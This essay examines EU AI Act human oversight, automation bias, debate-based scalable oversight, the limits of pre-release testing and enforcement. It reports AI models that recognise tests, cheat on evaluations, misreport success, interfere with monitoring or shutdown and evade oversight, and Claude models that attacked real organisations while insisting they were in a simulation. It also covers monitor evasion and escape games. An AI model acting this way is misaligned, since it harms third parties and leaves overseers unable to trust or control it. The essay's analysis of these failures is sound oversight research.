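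Automation bias varies a lot between tasks and people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, AI improved performance overall and automation bias occurred in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. On easy identification tasks, the West Point group's odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work.

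The experiment closest to our recruitment tool comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had already done a paid task, so the professionals could earn more by choosing well. About a third of the professionals had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had.

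The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, men with the generic AI, and neither with the fair AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute this behaviour to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it does better, rather than automation bias. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

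This result makes it harder for outsiders to judge an employer's oversight. A recruiter who overrides the tool in 40% of cases may be rejecting its good recommendations and accepting its discriminatory ones, even though her override rate makes her look independent.

Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child-welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from a self-driving car in danger. But a recruiter's mistakes are rarely as obvious as a lorry on the road ahead. The article also reports its writers' own experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

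### A duty to make people aware of a bias

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute and Hannah Ruschemeier of the University of Hagen, examines what the law can do about this bias. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law named one.

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias arises when the deployer puts the system to use. A software firm that supplies a hiring tool can design the screen and write the instructions, but it can't stop a supermarket from giving a tired recruiter 600 applications on a Friday afternoon. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will simply add a warning to the manual. They argue that this isn't enough, because Article 14 says people must be able to oversee the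 system "effectively". They also argue that deployers share the duty through Article 26.

Enforcing such a duty would be difficult. A single bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the tool. Experts could look at timestamps, and a recruiter who approved 200 scores at four seconds each would have trouble showing that she considered them. But often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. Suppose the provider promises that the tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. It then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The recruiter may still consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't rely on the 80% threshold, so it is unclear whether she was wrong to accept the tool's choice.

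Article 14's coverage of automation bias also has a gap. A tool that only checks work a person has already finished can fall outside the high-risk class, and therefore outside Article 14, even though its comments may lead that person to change a good decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for Article 14 to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's results support their view. The professionals in its study would have earned more if they had overridden the AI less often, and a warning about automation bias might have made them override it even more.

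The Parliament Magazine article calls for mandatory tests of oversight, which would be easier to enforce than an awareness requirement. A deployer could slip 100 known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many she catches. If she catches 75, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 66% and 83%. The test would provide little evidence of how well she catches errors that nobody thought to include.

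### When overriding makes the result worse

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant has the required experience. The system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 230 times. The system is right in 190 of these (95% × 20% × 1,000) and the reviewer in 40 (5% × 80% × 1,000), so the system is right in about 83% of disagreements. If its accuracy rises to 99%, it is right in 198 of 206 disagreements, or 96%.

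A reviewer who always insisted on her own answer would lower accuracy from 95% to 80%. To improve on the system, she has to know which disagreements to insist on. Say that, across 1,000 answers, she corrects 30 of the 40 system errors for which she has the right answer, and wrongly overrides only ten of the 190 correct answers she disagrees with. Accuracy then rises to 97%. With the better system, the same skill means that she corrects six of eight such errors but still wrongly overrides about ten of 198 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 99% to 98.6%. The better system makes too few errors for her corrections to outweigh her mistakes.

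The assumption that the recruiter's errors are independent of the tool's is also optimistic. If both misread the same confusingly written CVs, they will agree on the wrong answer and she will have no reason to look again.

Experiments fit this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. In over 95% of the human–AI systems studied, a person made the final decision. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. When the AI alone did better, the combination was worse than the AI by about the same amount. In one experiment, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. For identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%.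 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

On average, people working with AI still did better than people alone, though not always by much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Models have improved a great deal since, so the unfavourable case, in which the AI is better than its reviewer, is probably much more common now than in these experiments.

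People may be able to learn when to override a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same experiments and found tentative evidence that results were better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Not every overseer can get such feedback. A doctor may get a biopsy result a week later, but a recruiter never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done.

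There are still good reasons to override a system that is better on average. The reviewer may have information the system lacks, for example because the applicant phoned to correct a date. The 80% figure is then irrelevant, because she may be almost certain to be right on that point. She may also recognise an error without being better at the whole task. If the CV says 26 months of supervision and the tool recorded eight, she can find the mistake by reading the CV.

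The system may also have been built for the wrong goal. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85%), partly because it could use gender and nationality. A recruiter who overrode it to avoid discriminating might lower its measured accuracy and still be right, however good its predictions became, because the law doesn't let an employer discriminate to gain accuracy.

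### The hours it takes to review everything

Even a good reviewer needs time. Suppose a benefits office decides a million claims a year and a proper review takes ten minutes. That comes to about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff. If the reviewers recognise three-quarters of the system's errors, the work per error they find depends on how good the system is:

| System accuracy | Errors per million claims | Errors the reviewers find | Review hours per error found |
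|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50,000 | 37,500 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 750 | 222 |

At 99.9% accuracy, a reviewer would work for about six weeks to find one error. It is hard to stay alert for that long, and hard to justify the budget. If the reviewers also wrongly overrode 1% of the correct decisions, they would create almost 10,000 errors while removing 750.

The office could instead have two people review a random sample of 20,000 claims. They would correct very few mistakes, but they would notice if the error rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, because they would find about 150 errors instead of the expected 15. This is a sensible way to oversee a system, but it doesn't help a claimant outside the sample, who would need some other way to contest the decision.

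### Getting help from other AI

Researchers who expect AI to surpass its supervisors study scalable oversight, the use of AI help or special procedures to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. In one well-known method, debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. One model might defend the applicant's score of 58 while the other quotes the parts of her CV that the tool overlooked. Researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that the judge can follow the argument even when unable to find the answer alone.

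Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people to test whether a person can oversee a more capable system. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't help (51% before, 49% after). Combining several people's votes and giving confident people more weight produced the best result, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%.

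This is encouraging, but 58% is not much better than chance. When GPT-5.2 judged the same kind of question, it was right 85% of the time before reading the debate and 90% afterwards. Anyone who only wanted correct answers would have done better to ask GPT-5.2 alone. But debate is meant for cases where nobody knows whether to trust the stronger model, and a modest gain could still be valuable there. Most other AI judges gained little or nothing unless the researchers had first given them a belief about the topic, and some weaker ones got worse.

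Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at when AI judges benefit from a critic. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat its claims as testimony instead of checking them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit of a full debate.

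That finding suggests that the supermarket could use a second model to criticise the first one's scores. The second model could point out that the CV lists 26 months, and the recruiter could open the CV and look. This gives her a fact to check in place of a judgement she can't make reliably. It won't help if the criticism is too difficult for her to check, or if she accepts it as uncritically as she would have accepted the score.

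Developers can also use debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that this makes models less likely to game an AI grader. Extra rounds of debate helped more when the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its written reasoning, but the weakened judge was still less reliable than the ordinary one.

### How success changes with the capability gap

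*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the effect of a capability gap on oversight. The researchers used Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win ten games out of 11. The researchers took each model's general rating from a public site where people vote on answers, and measured how well the model played both sides of four oversight games.

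They also considered supervision in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If three stages each work 90% of the time, the chain works only 73% of the time. With the best number of stages for each game, they estimated the following success rates at a general gap of 400 points.

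| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Oversight appears to work best in Debate, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the capability gap grew, at a rate that depended on the task. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but not better at misleading the judge, whereas in Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more than the defender. It may therefore be possible to choose oversight tasks that favour the overseer.

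These percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the games were simple, the researchers told the models to deceive, and the models are now well over a year old. The downward trend matters more than the exact figures. It is compatible with the finding that a strong critic can help weak judges a lot, because a judge can improve that much and still fail more often than a stronger judge would.

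### Whether AI-assisted review counts as human oversight

Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee a high-risk system, so they can't hand the whole job to another AI, but it doesn't rule out AI help. The text on the European Commission's site refers to "interpretation tools and methods" and allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system. A recruiter who uses a critic model to find suspicious scores should therefore comply, as long as she understands what both models can and can't do and can override them.

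It would be harder to defend having a second model check every score while the recruiter received only a monthly summary. She could perhaps still stop the tool, but she could hardly disregard its output in a particular case. Two AI checkers would plainly not be enough for biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match separately.

The word "effectively" is the bigger difficulty. If the recruiter can't judge the critic any better than the tool, her presence meets the wording of Article 14 without adding much protection. A critic built on the same frontier model may miss the same errors as the tool. The deployer would need evidence that the recruiter and the critic together catch more errors than the recruiter alone, which it could get by testing them with known errors.

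Meeting Article 14's human oversight requirements wouldn't necessarily take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA ruling, a decision can count as automated even if a properly trained person oversaw it.

### What a stop button can do

The oversight problem changes when the AI acts by itself. Suppose the supermarket's tool becomes an agent that ranks 600 applicants, invites ten and emails rejections to the other 590. At ten emails a second, it sends all the rejections in 59 seconds. A recruiter who notices a mistake after a minute can't prevent any of them by pressing the stop button.

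*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. Both are difficult with agents. Halting an agent can also cause harm, for example if it has paid only half of a company's staff. Article 14 requires the system to halt "in a safe state", so the provider has to work out beforehand what that state would be. Some models have also interfered with attempts to monitor them or shut them down, so the stop mechanism shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation.

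A stop button is still useful against harm that builds up slowly, or when an agent keeps repeating a mistake. For faster harm, *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and then calls a person. The recruitment agent could halt automatically if it was about to reject more than 50 people in an hour. The recruiter could then take her time deciding whether to let it continue.

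*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies a similar idea to single actions. Reviewing an agent's work afterwards may not be enough if the agent emails outsiders, moves money or changes a live database, because nobody can reliably undo these actions. The system should hold them until a person approves them and meanwhile continue with whatever doesn't depend on them. Our agent could arrange the ten interviews while the 590 rejections waited for the recruiter's approval.

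Holding the system's actions for her approval gives the recruiter more time but doesn't improve her judgement. If she has to approve 590 rejections and nearly all are correct, she faces the same problem as the staff at the benefits office, and will probably start approving them in bulk. She may then become what the legal scholar Melanie Fink calls a "liability sponge", someone who is blamed for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented.

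The remaining option is to make more of the decisions before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight which only reacts to an agent's behaviour has structural limits, and that planning oversight in advance is compatible with Article 14. For the recruitment agent, this could mean a rule that it may never reject anyone whose CV it couldn't read completely, or that a person must read every application within five points of the cut-off. It is less clear who would be responsible for such rules. The supermarket knows which mistakes would hurt its applicants most, but it may not be able to enforce a limit that the software firm didn't build into the agent.

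## Whether testing can measure the risks of a model that surpasses its testers

Limits set before an agent starts work help only if the people who set them foresaw what the agent might do. Under the Code, the laboratory is supposed to find this out by testing its model before release. But testers may not recognise what a more capable model is doing, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

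### What each kind of evidence establishes

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try hard to bring it out. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI models attack a practice company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded. That proves the capability exists, but not that the public version would help an attacker, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Failure would have proved less, because poor prompts or a model holding back could have caused it. Developers use such tests to decide which risk level a model has reached. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities.

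A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it switches off monitoring that slows down its work. The result depends heavily on the situation, so a model that behaves well in 1,000 situations may still behave badly in the next.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The laboratory whose model tampered with its monitoring would have to argue that tampering is now rare, that the second monitor catches nearly all of it, and that nobody will run far more tasks than planned. One weak premise can ruin the argument, however good the rest of the evidence is. If the second monitor catches 90% of attempts instead of 99%, ten times as many go unnoticed.

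The simplest safety case is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues explained what a developer can argue once a model is capable of causing one, for example that safeguards would stop the model or that it wouldn't try. Capability tests can support the first argument. The others need tests of safeguards and propensities, which are harder to do well.

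The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires all these kinds of test, and the justification for release in the Model Report is effectively a safety case. But providers must define their risk tiers by capability, and can choose whether to include propensities. This is reasonable for weapons risks, where most of the danger comes from what the model could help someone do. It is less suitable for loss of control, because two equally capable models could differ greatly in how often they tamper with their monitoring.

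### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the laboratory runs 10,000 independent tests and the model never fails. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. A model with that failure rate would have a (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%, chance of passing every test. At the same rate, it could still fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses.

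| Independent tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the tests can't show that. 30,000 failures may be tolerable if each is a badly formatted CV, but even one may be too many if it is an agent escaping its developer's control. If each test took ten hours, the 300 million tests in the last row would take 3 billion hours of running time.

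The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that they weren't in experiments on six frontier models whose agents could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. A laboratory that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will fail as a team.

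Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real tasks have a feature that is missing from every test, and the model fails at a tenth of those tasks. The model will then fail 200,000 times in 100 million uses because of this feature, but the laboratory will see none of these failures, however many tests it runs.

A similar problem arises if the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 and behaves well in those only because it recognises them. Then only the other 1,000 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 0.3%, or 300,000 failures. The laboratory would have to know how many tests the model had recognised to make even this correction.

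### Whether models recognise tests and act on it

Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, and stronger models have come out since.

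This shows what models can do when asked, not whether they consider unprompted that they are being tested, though some do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being in a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in other tests, but warns that models may be aware without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that warning, because the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

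The evidence is less clear on how much this recognition changes behaviour. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), several studies link a model's stated awareness of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In one experiment, altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

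These findings may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. A model can also try to game a test and misjudge its purpose. Forkast reports that when Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deliberate underperformance, the model tried to work out what the testers wanted, but in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what they were measuring.

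The mere suspicion that a model recognises a test can make the test unusable. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was probably the honest decision, but it left the developer with less evidence.

### Models that treated real systems as a simulation

In July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and breached the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic initially attributed the break-ins mostly to this mistake, because the models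 had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and corrected this explanation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then got into a real security company's database. Anthropic's researchers showed pieces of the evidence, one at a time and without the preceding context, to other copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that its reasoning was biased towards interpretations that let it finish the task.

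The other models failed in different ways. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, treating the company as part of the exercise.

People usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. Here, models took harmful actions while claiming that nothing around them was real. Mythos 5 made the same claim on the real internet, so the claim is a weak reason for a developer to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation.

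Anthropic's audit before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never set a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This is the missing feature in the calculation above, and running the old tests a million more times wouldn't have revealed it. Anthropic has now added such tests. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to tell how often they would do so in real use. Anthropic calls building representative alignment tests an open research problem.

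These incidents may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the models were running without the safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would reliably catch it. However, the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning misled them too. Anthropic was assessing its own models, although it has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

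### What a low rate of cheating can mean

Models also cheat on capability tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach a goal. All five models AISI checked tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to the Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). More capable models did not consistently cheat more. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking them is a poor way to detect cheating. AISI's staff check the runs by hand, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may not want to allow time for this.

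METR (2026) could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a time horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person about ten hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. If a provider's framework put the boundary between two risk tiers at 100 hours, the model's tier would depend on the scoring rule.

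METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other scores OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in capabilities. That inference is sensible but would be much riskier for a model that broke with the trend.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. It includes the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

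| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The low rates are less precise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

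A low rate of detected cheating is harder to interpret than a high one, because it could mean either that the developer has trained the model well or that the model has become better at not getting caught. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since a developer that notices this would probably notice worse behavior. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection, and it thinks traditional testing before release can't determine whether they have.

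GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, has a very low rate on Gray Swan's test. Better training may well be the whole explanation, and the model is unlikely to have memorised the test items because Gray Swan keeps them private. But it could still have recognised that they were tests. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, reported that OpenAI stated in its own launch material that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes tried to evade oversight.

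Records of real use avoid some of this uncertainty because they show how models behave outside tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% involved severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% involved severe misreporting of success. But such records exist only after people have started using a model, which is too late for the worst risks.

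### When tests changed a release

Imperfect tests have nevertheless affected what developers release. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic blamed a training problem, which it said it had largely fixed before release. Anthropic also gave the released version stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable parameters to run more safety tests. In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

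Testing was useful in these cases mainly because it gave developers a reason to be careful. One convincing demonstration of a dangerous capability is enough to do that, even if the testing is incomplete. Anthropic went further with its safeguards for Opus 4, acting without having shown that the model was dangerous. But developers made all these decisions themselves, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra despite knowing that it sometimes tried to evade oversight.

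### What the Code requires when no method is good enough

The Code requires providers to use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A company therefore cannot rely on last year's tests when better ones exist. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions one possible improvement, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. If this worked reliably on frontier models, signatories would probably have to use it or something as good. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to look for because they had trained it into the model.

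Even the best available method can be inadequate, so the Code also requires external validity, meaning that results must be a usable proxy for behaviour outside the test. A provider may show this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, but that wouldn't show whether the model had noticed the differences. The drafters knew of this problem, since they listed a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk.

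The Code has no specific rule for a risk that nobody can measure adequately, but it requires the provider's safety margin to take into account the limitations of its assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A provider that can't justify calling the risks acceptable must not proceed. Finding no problems in tests that the model may have recognised as tests is a poor justification, so a provider that takes these provisions seriously would need other grounds for release.

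One option is to assume the worst about the model and rely on safeguards. Our laboratory expected 120,000 tasks a year and accepted at most two unnoticed cases of tampering. If it assumed that the model would tamper in every task, its second monitor would have to catch more than 99.998% of attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, the laboratory would have to test the monitor on about 180,000 independent attempts without a single miss. It could generate those attempts by instructing the model to tamper, so the test wouldn't depend on how the model behaves without such instructions. But a model that surpasses its testers might find a way around the monitor that none of the 180,000 attempts had used.

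A provider could also release the model to a few vetted customers, watch closely and expand access gradually. This is a good way to learn about frequent, reversible failures such as misreported work, but a poor way to learn about a failure that might happen once and be impossible to undo.

A provider could also formally comply while doing much less, since it sets its own limits and safety margin. So the state-of-the-art requirement helps against a company that ignores better tests, but when no adequate test exists, much depends on how cautious the company already is.

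The Code is stricter when evidence changes. A provider must update its Model Report if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model materially undermines its case for release, or if developments materially undermine the external validity of its tests. Anthropic's incidents arguably meet both conditions. Another signatory that had relied on similar cybersecurity tests might therefore have to reassess its own model, even if that model had never left its test environment.

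## Whether either set of rules can be enforced

A developer that should reassess its model after another company's incident, or a supermarket that should explain a rejection, might not do so unless a regulator can detect the failure and compel it to act. Under the AI Act, supervision of the supermarket falls mainly to national authorities, many of which were behind schedule in 2026. The AI Office supervises the developer, and its safety unit reportedly has between 36 and about 40 people.

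### When the employer doesn't answer

If the supermarket ignores the applicant's request for an explanation, she can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as can anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act. The authority can demand documents she couldn't get herself, such as the software firm's records of how it tested the tool. It must take her complaint into account, but the Act doesn't require it to investigate her case or give her a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the data protection authority has three months to tell her about the progress or outcome of her complaint, and she can go to court if it doesn't.

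In some countries it may also be unclear whom to complain to. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025. The figure is a rough measure, because a country can have a working authority without having sent the notification, or send it without hiring anyone. But delays in getting authorities in place were one official reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so the problem clearly went beyond missing notifications.

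Article 99(4) of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of listed obligations. The list includes the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for not telling the applicant that it used a high-risk system. If it told her but refused to explain the decision, Article 99(4) would provide no fine.

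Article 86 can still be enforced. Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators, which include deployers. Each country should therefore have some penalty for refusing to give an explanation, but it might be a warning in one country and a large fine in another.

The applicant could probably also ask a national court to order the supermarket to explain, because EU regulations are binding law in every member state. The Act doesn't give her a right to compensation. Discrimination law may put more pressure on the supermarket. In *Meister* (C-415/10), a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant, the EU Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination. The employer then has to disprove it.

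Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can help her too. Article 77, as amended by the AI Omnibus, lets them obtain documentation that companies keep under the AI Act. They ask the market surveillance authority for it, and the authority must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could use this to see the software firm's bias tests, although it would have to know enough to ask for them.

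Collective actions could help people who never ask for an explanation. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to enforce the AI Act through representative actions. They could seek an order requiring a bank to explain its refusals properly to all its customers. But the directive behind these actions protects consumers, and job applicants normally don't count as consumers. They would have to rely on trade unions, where national law lets unions sue, or on non-profit bodies that can represent people under the GDPR.

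### What the Commission can do to a developer

Only the Commission can enforce Article 55, and it does so through the AI Office. The Commission can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), order measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can order a developer to reduce such a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

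The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At 3%, a developer with a turnover of €30 billion would risk a fine of €900 million, much less than the €5 billion of expected damage in the earlier example of a release with a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The threat of losing access to the EU market is probably the better deterrent.

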